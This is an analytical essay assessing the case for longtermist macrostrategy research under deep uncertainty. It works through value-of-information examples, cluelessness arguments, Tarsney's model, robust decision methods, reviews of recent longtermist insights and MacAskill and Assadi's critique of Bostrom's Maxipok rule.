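A government will have to choose between Bostrom's open global investment, a joint international project and ordinary regulation before anyone knows how advanced AI will turn out. This is a decision under deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. The best defence of macrostrategy starts from decisions like this one, where officials have no good science to use instead of speculative research, however weak that research looks by comparison.

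The parts of this defence appear in the lecture on crucial considerations that Bostrom gave in 2014 and in Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They fit together as four premises:

1. People are already making choices that affect the long-run future.
2. If nobody analyses those effects, hidden guesses about them determine the choice.
3. Analysis can improve the choice, even when it is speculative.
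4. People who wait for strong evidence may act too late.

If all four are true, somebody should study the long-run future now, with whatever methods are available.

### Long-run effects and hidden guesses

The first premise applies to far more choices than the defence needs. A trip to the shops may delay a driver by a minute, which changes when a couple conceives a child and therefore which people exist over the following centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that effects like these undermine any attempt to base decisions on the overall good. Greaves replied in 2016 that such effects cancel out when people compare trivial options, because nobody has reason to expect the unpredictable consequences of one trip to be better than those of another.

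If she is right, a choice's long-run effects are not worth studying merely because they exist. The defence works only for choices whose effects tend to be either good or bad, for reasons that research could discover. Greaves and MacAskill think that funding AI safety is one such choice. They consider it too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

The second premise treats someone who ignores the far future as having made a guess about it. But a minister who spends a budget on hospitals instead of preventing pandemics may have no view about the long run and may simply be keeping a promise to patients. A macrostrategist can say that the minister's choice makes sense only if the long-run benefits of prevention are small, but this assumes that everyone ought to decide by expected value, which many critics dispute. The premise is more convincing when a decision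 necessarily involves the distant future. Engineers who design a store for nuclear waste have to assume something about who will live above it in 10,000 years, and others can criticise that assumption more easily if the engineers write it down.

### What research adds to a decision

A small calculation shows when the third premise holds. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a foundation can choose option A, which is worth 10 for certain, or option B, which is worth 100 with probability 0.3 and −50 otherwise. B has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so without research the foundation chooses A. With perfect research it would choose B in the 30% of cases where B is good and A in the rest. This has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37, so the value of the information is 37 − 10 = 27.

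Now suppose the researchers are right only 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. They recommend B correctly in 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8) and wrongly in 14% (0.7 × 0.2), and recommend A in the other 62%. If the foundation follows their advice, its expected value is

0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 50 + 0.62 × 10 = 23.2,

so the research adds about 13. If they are right only 60% of the time, they recommend B correctly in 18% of cases and wrongly in 28%. Even after a favourable report, B is then worth only about 8.7 on average, which is less than the 10 from A. The foundation should choose A whatever the report concludes, so the research adds nothing.

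In this example, research becomes useful once it is right about 61% of the time. Less accurate research does no harm if the foundation knows how unreliable it is. But if the foundation thinks the researchers are right 80% of the time when they are right half the time, following them lowers the foundation's expected value from 10 to 2.5.

Higher stakes do not make unreliable research useful. Suppose B's good outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 100. B is now the better choice without any research, and researchers who are right 80% of the time again add nothing, because B is worth more than A even after an unfavourable report. They would have to be right about 88% of the time to change the decision. People who multiply a modest probability by an astronomical stake are in much the same position, since the stake is usually large enough to determine their choice without any research.

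The defence depends on how reliable macrostrategic research is, which nobody has measured. Greaves and MacAskill call research a "meta-option". Even if no current project looked better for the far future than bed nets do for the near future, society could fund research to look for one that did, provided that later governments or donors took notice of the results. They argue that a critic who rejects this would have to be nearly certain that no good project exists, will ever exist, or could be found through research.

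That standard is too high. In the example, B is good 30% of the time, which is far from impossible. Yet research that is right 60% of the time still can't help the foundation choose it. A critic only needs to show that the researchers can't tell good projects from bad ones well enough.

The calculation gives the fourth premise some support. If the perfect research is so slow that option B has more than about a 51% chance of disappearing before the results arrive, quick research that is right 80% of the time is worth more. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can therefore justify rougher work than someone who expects it in a century. But the premise doesn't establish how much time is left, and anyone who raises an alarm can claim that it will soon be too late.

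Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that society could save now and spend later, through a fund with a mission to benefit the far future. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, and by 1990 the money had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. If a fund earned 5% a year and had a 2% chance each year of losing everything, it would have an 87% chance of failing within a century, but its expected value would be 17 times the original sum. Saving suits people who think the important decisions will come later, but is no use to those who think AI will settle them within 20 years. The choice between acting and saving therefore depends on dates that forecasters have been bad at predicting.

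### When each consideration reverses the last

The hardest objection to the third premise comes from Bostrom's own lecture. He describes a "deliberation ladder", a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions. One of his examples, which draws partly on Drexler's work, asks whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
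2. Don't fund it, because it could produce weapons that threaten humanity's existence.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it at once, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier has further to go and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation.
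6. Oppose the funding, because advanced AI should come first. It could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of AI.
7. Don't oppose it, because opposition would antagonise scientists, and a small group can achieve more by befriending them and suggesting safeguards.

The advice has reversed six times, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the seventh step should be the last. Each step is sensible, but hardly any rest on evidence. Step 3 relies on the untestable conjecture that people will eventually develop every useful technology, and step 5 on a guess about when people start to worry. AI has since advanced far ahead of molecular manufacturing, which is the order step 6 recommends, whether or not anyone should have tried to bring it about.

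Suppose *n* considerations remain undiscovered, and each has an independent chance *s* of reversing the advice. Today's advice agrees with the final verdict if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

(1 + (1 − 2*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ 2.

If *s* is 10% and five considerations remain, today's advice has a 66% chance of being right. If ten remain, the chance falls to 55%, which would make the advice worthless to the foundation choosing between A and B. If *s* is 50%, a single missing consideration makes the advice no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows *n* or *s*, and Bostrom chose his example because it reverses so often, so it can't be used to estimate them.

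Bostrom thinks that utilitarians are especially likely to meet such ladders. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but most of what utilitarians care about lies in distant times and places that nobody has experienced. He says he has no crisp solution, and offers some partial remedies:

- Avoid hasty action, especially if it is irrevocable.
- Pay for more analysis to find the missing considerations.
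- Change one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to demand.
- Allow for uncertainty about morality, for instance by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.
- Give more weight to near-term and personal goals while the altruistic verdict is unstable.
- Build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely.

The advice to change estimates less is easy to apply. Suppose a new argument implies that a plan once valued at 100 is worth −100, but there is a 30% chance that a later argument will restore the original figure. The plan's expected value is then 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100 = −40. The plan is still bad, but less than half as bad as the new argument implied. Doing more analysis is a weaker remedy, because analysis produced the reversals. It helps only if the reversals eventually stop or become rarer.

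Bostrom also looked for "signposts", by analogy with chess programs. A chess program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the position by rough signs such as the number of pieces left. A good signpost for humanity would be easy to recognise and reliably good or bad. Bostrom tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware, faster progress in controlling AI, and more international peace. He could not tell whether economic growth was good or bad. He even came to doubt that preventing smaller catastrophes was good, as he had first thought, because a small disaster might lead people to adopt better safeguards against a large one.

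### Cluelessness

People face what Greaves calls complex cluelessness when they have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option would be better than those of another, other reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Bed nets, for example, save children's lives, but they may also change population growth, prosperity and politics for generations, and one can make a case that these changes are good overall or that they are bad.

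In 2020 Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, went further, arguing that the evidence about the far future supports only a wide range of probabilities. On one permissive rule, a person may choose any option unless another does better under every probability in the range. If the range is wide enough, hardly any option does, and it becomes unclear whether giving to a highly effective charity is better than giving to a much less effective one. This argument would undermine macrostrategists' advice, but also any recommendation of bed nets based on their total effect on the world.

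Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, but think that all reasonable numbers favour the far future. They estimate that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To make AI safety look worse than bed nets, they suppose that only 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, that the chance of catastrophe from AI is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001% of that chance. Spending on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination unreasonable and doubt that even a reasonable range of probabilities would include it, though they acknowledge that this is contentious.

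All three of these numbers concern the size of the benefit, but a person who is clueless doubts that there is a benefit at all. Suppose a billion dollars of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing one, perhaps by speeding up dangerous research. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people at stake, the work still saves ten lives per $100 in expectation, 400 times as many as bed nets. If the chance of causing a catastrophe is instead 1.1 in 100,000, the work loses ten lives per $100 in expectation. Nobody can estimate the two chances closely enough to tell these cases apart. Greaves and MacAskill can fairly reply that people who set out to make AI safer will probably succeed more often than they backfire, but that reply rests on trust in those people's intentions and competence, and the astronomical numbers are no evidence for it.

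They are less confident about their argument's reliance on tiny probabilities, which they regard as one of the most plausible reasons it might fail. They reply that the probabilities are not so tiny for a whole society. They estimate that a billion dollars has a better chance of preventing an AI catastrophe than one in a million, which is the risk of death on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and cyclists wear helmets against that risk. They concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds as small as a single donor's share of that chance. The comparison with helmets also overlooks the fact that cyclists can learn their risk from accident records.

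### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill raise another difficulty by imagining someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. This person would probably not have thought of promoting science, and might have helped to spread Christianity by force. People today may be missing something just as important.

They reply that every model leaves out details, and that a careful person can add a catch-all possibility for everything nobody has thought of. They also say their argument needs only a lower bound on how much good is possible, so undiscovered projects would strengthen it. But the medieval case is as much about undiscovered effects of known projects, and these could make a lower bound negative. In a 2021 talk, the philosopher Joe Roussos also objected that the catch-all needs a value before anyone can include it in a calculation, and that it is unclear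 where that value would come from.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) concludes from such gaps that people who care equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times have no basis for comparing strategies. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Second, they have no such reason if they understand the consequences too coarsely. Third, they do understand consequences across the whole cosmos too coarsely, for any pair of actions.

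Weak evidence in favour of a project can leave people unable to tell whether it helps. Suppose that a project to make AI safer is worth anything from −50 to 100, depending on what one assumes about the unknowns. Evidence that adds 1 to every estimate changes the range to −49 to 101, which still includes both harm and benefit. DiGiovanni gives a similar answer to those who say that people's intuitions are at least slightly better than chance. He also denies that unknown effects cancel out, because they would have to balance exactly, and each newly discovered consideration changes what people should expect of the undiscovered ones. One reader replied that if people know how their estimates are biased, they should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests several corrections in different directions.

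*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that DiGiovanni does not make clear how coarse an understanding has to be before people should stop trusting their best guess. DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. This test separates choosing a birthday present from improving the cosmos, but it is much less helpful with cases in between, such as whether a treaty would make war less likely over the next 50 years.

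The argument also undermines more than a critic of macrostrategy might want. DiGiovanni applies it to research and saving as well, since both have unknown side effects, so it undermines the meta-option. But it equally undermines the complaint that macrostrategists waste money that would do more good elsewhere, if "more good" means good across the cosmos. Other reasons for acting remain, including honesty, compassion and the welfare of people whose lives we can foresee. A person who wants their grandchildren to live can try to prevent a pandemic without knowing how that will affect distant galaxies.

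### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks the narrower question of whether the importance of the future grows faster than people's ability to influence it fades. He accepts that people should maximise expected value and can assign precise probabilities, but chooses most of his other assumptions to be unfavourable to longtermism.

He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work against existential risk would raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years by some amount *p*. After that date, "nullifying events" happen at a rate *r* and erase the difference the money made. A later catastrophe would do this by destroying the civilisation that the money saved. So would the evolution of another intelligent species on an Earth without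 humans, since there would then be a civilisation anyway. The expected value of the work is

*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) × e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*,

where *V*(*t*) is the value that a surviving civilisation produces each year and e<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney reaches a very low figure for *p* by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so *p* is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He thinks one could justify a figure several orders of magnitude higher.

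If humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. As long as it stays within the galaxy, the value of the work is then roughly proportional to *p* ÷ *r*<sup>4</sup>, so doubling *r* divides the value by 16. With 300 million people around an average star, the work beats public health if *r* is below about 1.3% per century, the threshold Thorstad cites. Tarsney also considers stars surrounded by computers that run happy minds, and values each one about three million billion times as highly.

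If humanity stays on Earth, the future is worth much less. With ten billion people alive at a time, the value of the work is proportional to *p* ÷ *r*. Using Tarsney's *p*, the work beats public health only if *r* is below about two in a million per century, which is lower than Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone. If *p* is a thousand times larger, the threshold rises to 0.2% per century, so the case for longtermism without space settlement depends heavily on how much a dollar changes the odds of survival.

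Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends heavily on those probabilities. Suppose, for example, that someone is 99% sure that *r* is 10% per century and gives a 1% chance to 0.1%. In the version with settled stars, the work is worth less than a thousandth as much as public health at the higher rate and about 30,000 times as much at the lower rate. The 1% chance therefore makes its expected value about 300 times that of public health. Chappell's argument about lasting safety has the same structure.

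The model does not help settle the dispute about cluelessness. Tarsney notes that *p* is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative, but says that a person will consider the work only if they judge *p* to be positive. DiGiovanni denies that people are in a position to make that judgment.

### Rules that ask less of prediction

Some analysts would stop looking for the right probabilities. *How to think about an uncertain future* argues that expected-value calculations suit comparisons of well-studied health charities but are often the wrong tool for other decisions. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose "robust satisficing", in which people decide what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

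Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, built a practical method on this idea called Robust Decision Making. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a study of climate policy that Lempert and David Robalino published in 2000. They simulated many people and firms choosing how to use energy, and compared a carbon tax, subsidies for efficient technology, and both together. The evidence allowed far too many combinations of assumptions to test them all, so a computer search selected 1,611 representative ones. For each combination, they measured each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best of the three. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became more productive at larger scale or people learned about it by using it. The method's last step is to search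 for combinations of assumptions under which the recommended policy fails.

People using this method don't have to agree on one set of probabilities, but they still have to decide what counts as good enough. In the foundation's example, an outcome of at least zero might be enough. Option A meets that standard in both cases and option B in only one, so A is more robust. If the standard is instead a regret of no more than 60, B is more robust, because it falls 60 short of the best option when it goes badly, while A falls 90 short when B would have gone well. Lempert and colleagues commonly use regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining satisfactory outcomes that way.

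Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that methods for decisions under deep uncertainty implicitly reintroduce probabilities. To find that a policy does well in more futures than its rival, an analyst has to count futures, and the count depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Splitting one bad future into ten variants makes it count ten times, which looks much like giving it a higher probability. They suggest a possible answer for analysts who count sets of probabilities, since none of these needs to be the correct one, but they find the problem harder to avoid when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

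They do find an argument for accepting good-enough options instead of counting how often each option comes first. Each set of probabilities is like a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a tax with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins. But if someone proposes a second, slightly more generous combination, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the tax alone would win with 40%. If voters can approve of every option they find satisfactory, most who approve of one combination will approve of the other, so adding the second doesn't make the tax alone win.

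Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with these recent methods. Existing studies examine how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. The methods also require a simulation. Economists have reasonable models of how people respond to a carbon tax, but nobody has comparable models of a civilisation that settles other stars. Robust methods require fewer probability estimates, but the problem of unawareness remains, because an analyst can test a strategy only against futures that somebody has thought to include.

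### Which advice survives

The table applies these rules to five kinds of macrostrategic advice. In the last column, "no support" means that DiGiovanni's argument removes the impartial case for the advice, not that the advice is bad.

| Advice | Maximise expected value | The same, ignoring tiny probabilities | Robust satisficing | Suspend judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put existential risk before everything else | Survives, given some credence in lasting safety | Survives at most for large joint efforts | Fails | No support |
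| Fund particular protections, such as pandemic prevention | Survives | Survives | Survives | Near-term reasons only |
| Speed up or slow down a technology | Depends on the latest consideration | Depends on the latest consideration | Usually fails | No support |
| Build worldwide surveillance | Depends on the risk of tyranny | Depends on the risk of tyranny | Fails | No support |
| Avoid irreversible steps and study further | Survives if the research is reliable enough | Survives if the research is reliable enough | Mostly survives | No support |

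Putting existential risk first fails the robustness test because it gives poor results in many plausible futures, including those in which the danger was small, the work had no effect or another disaster soon followed. Surveillance fails because it could lead to permanent tyranny, which nobody would consider good enough. Slowing a technology might pass if it burdened people little and they could reverse it, but most proposals to slow AI would place a heavy burden on someone.

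Avoiding irreversible steps is a fairly good strategy under deep uncertainty, although doing nothing can be irreversible too. For example, delaying a vaccine programme to keep options open may let a pandemic spread until those options are gone.

Pandemic prevention does best across the table, but the case for it depends least on macrostrategy. A government could justify much of the spending by the benefit to people already alive, without estimating *p*, *r* or the number of stars.

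## Whether the research yields findings that change decisions

Nobody has measured how accurate macrostrategic research is, but some of the people who do or fund it have asked what it has found. Daniel (2020), the FHI researcher who debated prediction with Masrani, asked the EA Forum this question in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*. Daniel wanted ideas first discovered since 2015, not older ideas that had only become more widely known.

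### A high threshold and few candidates

To show how important an idea had to be, Daniel gave three examples from before 2015: longtermism, the claim that people are more likely than nature to cause human extinction, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with results that might be far from ideal by default.

He considered the "unilateralist's curse" a borderline case. The curse is the tendency for harmful things to happen when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous result safe to publish, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish it.

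Tobias Baumann, who works on risks of vast future suffering, answered that nothing since 2015 had been both new and major by this standard. He still thought the work valuable, mainly for its many smaller insights and for developing and spreading older ideas. Effective altruists were considering more causes, such as space governance, than in 2015, and their views on AI had become more varied.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, thought the phrase "major insights" was loaded because it seemed to count only abstract ideas that overturn accepted views. She had seen good work since 2015 on when and how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, and on whether donors should give now or later. None of it was definitive, but she found all of it useful for deciding where the foundation's money should go. Her testimony is the most relevant in the discussion because it concerns real grants,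 though she did not name a grant that would have gone elsewhere without the research.

Daniel thought the Long Reflection came closest to a counterexample, but he was not sure that it made sense or was desirable. Owen Cotton-Barratt, also of FHI, proposed that people should pay extra attention to dangers that arrive unexpectedly early, because nobody else will get the chance to deal with them. Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 10 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 40. People will have done 1,000 person-years of safety work by the early date and 10,000 by the late one. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total, a year spent on the early scenario is worth 2.5 times as much as a year spent on the late one (0.2 ÷ 1,000 against 0.8 ÷ 10,000), even though the late one is four times as likely. This argument could change what a researcher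 does tomorrow. Cotton-Barratt didn't know of anyone stating it before 2015, but thought it was simple enough that several people might have discovered it earlier.

The longest argument was about investing money to give away later. That idea is at least as old as Benjamin Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia, but the economist Philip Trammell specified more exactly when it makes sense. He understood Robin Hanson to recommend it whenever interest rates are positive, or higher than economic growth. For donors who want to help the poor, Trammell's condition is that interest rates include compensation for the recipients' own impatience. Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year, which makes an extra pound worth 4% less to its recipients each year. At 4% interest, a donor gains nothing by waiting, although both of Hanson's conditions hold. If impatience pushes the rate up to 5%, a donor who does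 not share that impatience gains roughly 1% a year by waiting. Trammell's refinement of the old idea therefore reverses the advice in some cases.

Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that people had discussed this privately between 2008 and 2012. Trammell asked him and Cotton-Barratt to publish any other insights they had, so that newcomers would not have to rediscover them. When people in a field keep so much in private correspondence, it is hard to tell which ideas are new, and ideas that few people can read will not change many decisions.

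In November, Daniel agreed with Baumann that no single idea met his threshold. He saw broader changes, such as more attention to different ways AI could go wrong, but was unsure how much macrostrategic research had caused them. One suggestion he had received was the discovery that molecular nanotechnology is not a major existential risk. In FHI's 2008 survey, weapons made with it had tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Daniel could not tell whether people had since learned something or had become more interested in AI, and he was not sure the risk was minor. A drop in concern that a field's own researchers can't explain is poor evidence of a finding.

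### Thirty essays on longtermism

Five years later, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* (OscarD, 2025) applied a similar test to *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Greaves and Thorstad. OscarD imagined being a junior adviser to the head of a large organisation sympathetic to longtermism, who had been told to report any new idea that could significantly change the organisation's work. OscarD read part of every essay and all of some, and found no idea that clearly qualified.

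OscarD assessed 30 essays, not counting the introduction. Four restated good but familiar ideas, including Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism. Another 14 seemed too remote from practical decisions or added too little. The other 12 relied on moral or factual assumptions that OscarD did not share. Seven essays received honourable mentions, one of them for proposing that citizens' assemblies judge how well earlier assemblies had served the future.

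The 12 essays with different assumptions are a problem for the test. One argues that, in standard population models, preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective. OscarD set it aside largely because it neglects digital minds and the settlement of space. That may be a good reason to reject its conclusion, but if the essay is right, a longtermist organisation should change what it does. An adviser who reports only ideas that fit the organisation's existing outlook will miss many of the considerations that could overturn its plans.

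OscarD's standard also seems lower than Daniel's. The examples of ideas that would have met it include the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom published in 2019 and nobody had proposed in answer to Daniel, and the debates about the time of perils and about consequences that nobody has thought of. By that standard, the years since 2015 look reasonably productive.

OscarD thought the most likely explanation for the result was that such books exist to make a subject academically respectable, and that the best new ideas appear earlier, in blog posts and working papers. OscarD therefore considered the collection weak evidence that ideas are running out. A commenter called "cb" agreed that longtermist ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, but said the book had barely changed their view. cb also thought people somewhat overrated big abstract ideas compared with facts about the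 present. For example, a more capable species obviously might threaten humanity, but this matters for decisions only if people may soon build something like one. OscarD replied that important empirical findings would count too, and might still be easier to find.

### Why large ideas have become rarer

Stefan Schubert suggested in reply to Daniel that early researchers were so good that they quickly found most of the major ideas. A shortage of recent ideas cannot establish this, because there would also be a shortage if researchers had run out of ways to find them. Checking whether the early ideas have held up is more useful. For example, the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution is much easier to defend now than in 2015.

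The claim that people endanger humanity more than nature does has also held up when tested. Sandberg describes a 2019 paper in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used evidence from the distant past to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. A simple version of the reasoning is that if natural disasters had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, humans would have had about two chances in a billion of lasting 200,000 years. The researchers also had to consider whether the result is biased because only a species that survived could make the calculation. Their result strengthened the case for a priority that FHI already had.

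The method has not settled some other questions, such as whether economic growth is good or bad for the long-run future. By 2020 Aschenbrenner had written a paper modeling growth and existential risk. Daniel thought it was excellent, but it had not occurred to him to change his overall view of growth because of it. He expected to learn a lot once there were 10 to 100 papers like it.

Daniel preferred this kind of progress. He would rather have ten thorough answers to narrow questions than ten shallow answers to a large one, even if eight of the thorough ones proved useless, because other people could build on the remaining two. Most sciences work this way, as does much of the recent research on AI, where researchers keep getting evidence from new systems. The approach is less promising for growth, because a hundred good papers could still leave growth's total effect unclear if that effect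 depends on something none of them covers.

It may also be too early to judge. Daniel pointed out that some scientific papers, including Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on artificial neural networks, go unrecognized for decades.

### The case against Maxipok

One recent argument would change decisions considerably if people accepted it. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper for Forethought, that even strong longtermists should not make this their only aim, because people may be able to make a surviving civilisation permanently better or worse.

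In their example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also make civilisation less diverse and more authoritarian, lowering the value of the future by 5% for as long as it lasts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action, the action changes expected value by

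(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

If *K*<sub>b</sub> is 1 and there are no other risks, this comes to 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Maxipok counts only the 0.01, so it recommends the government.

The answer depends on how long the harm lasts. If the government had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, and otherwise did little lasting harm, the expected loss would be 0.005 and the government would be worth having. MacAskill and Assadi argue that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. They also think that whoever first settles a distant star could probably defend it. They consider this kind of "lock-in" at least as likely this century as extinction. Nobody can check this judgment, or the forecasts of extinction, against past cases.

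Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, and nobody could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three defences of it.

| Why futures might fall into two groups | MacAskill and Assadi's reply |
|---|---|
| Any fairly good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it | An immortal dictator might not care what is best, or might avoid finding out |
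| Value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations come close to it | Badness seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously |
| The best use of resources is over 1,000 times better than nearly all other likely uses, so a future without it is worth almost nothing | This may or may not be true, and different groups could use their shares differently |

MacAskill and Assadi's strongest point is about shares. If 30% of resources go to the best use and the rest produce almost nothing, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is neither excellent nor worthless. But if a million independent groups each had a 30% chance of choosing the best use, the share of resources going to it would almost always be very close to 30%. Surviving futures would then be nearly equal in value, and avoiding catastrophe would again take priority unless people today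 could change the 30%. MacAskill and Assadi think people could, by giving better moral views slightly more influence before settlement begins.

MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter rule than Maxipok, the one Bostrom proposed. In their version, for the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, so one example in which it fails doesn't refute it. A critic has to offer a rule that usually works better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest avoiding harmful lock-in and improving any lock-in that happens. Their suggestion covers more of what matters but is harder to apply, since people who agree that extinction would be terrible may disagree about which institutions should be permanent.

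### Progress or another reversal

Beckstead (2013) had already made the basic objection to Maxipok in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, which argued that Bostrom's reasoning supports improving humanity's long-term potential in general and gives no special reason to do so by reducing existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi add an account of what would have to be true for Bostrom's rule to work. This is progress, because people who disagree about the rule now know that they should argue about Dichotomy and about how long institutions can last. MacAskill co-wrote the best-known case for strong longtermism, so his criticism of the rule is also evidence against the view that a closed group is protecting its doctrines.

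But the argument relies on very little new evidence about the world. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gave people a reason to favour stronger global government, and the new example gives them a reason to oppose it. Both examples use invented numbers, and a risk of 6% instead of 1% would reverse the conclusion again. MacAskill and Assadi describe their paper as part of a longer development in which concern widened from nuclear winter to extinction and then to existential risk. Each wider principle is less likely to omit something important, but its guidance is less definite.

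The two rules differ less in practice than in theory. MacAskill and Assadi still consider reducing existential risk important, and some of their proposals, such as international agreements to slow the development of AGI, might also reduce it. The rules conflict mainly over measures that make humanity safer by concentrating power.

### Fields that others took over

Sandberg offers another way to judge the research, by the topics that FHI took up early and others continued. He compares the institute to a greenhouse for such topics. FHI pioneered systematic surveys of experts' expectations about AI, which are now common. Its researchers also published at AI conferences when many engineers doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

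By this measure, research can be valuable even if its first conclusions are wrong. Research also changed FHI's own decisions. Around 2010, the institute moved away from the ethics of human enhancement because enhancement seemed likely to have only minor effects over the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes. Nordmann had complained three years earlier that such speculation wasted attention, and on this subject FHI partly came to agree with him.

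It is much harder to say how much of the later growth FHI caused. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI was often not the only early participant, and that its associates did most of the work of building some fields. If AI safety would have become an established subject five years later without FHI, the institute deserves credit only for those five years. Estimating the delay would require comparing AI safety with a similar topic that had no such institute behind it, and nobody seems to have done that.

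Comparing FHI's own topics provides a rough substitute. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer, and it published a roadmap the next year. By Sandberg's account, activity has grown steadily since, but the field remains small and specialised. AI safety grew much faster, while AI itself was advancing rapidly. This suggests that early support from FHI was not enough to make a field large, although FHI also put far more effort into AI.

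A field's size is also poor evidence that its founders were right. The ethics of nanotechnology grew quickly too, while molecular manufacturing remained imaginary.
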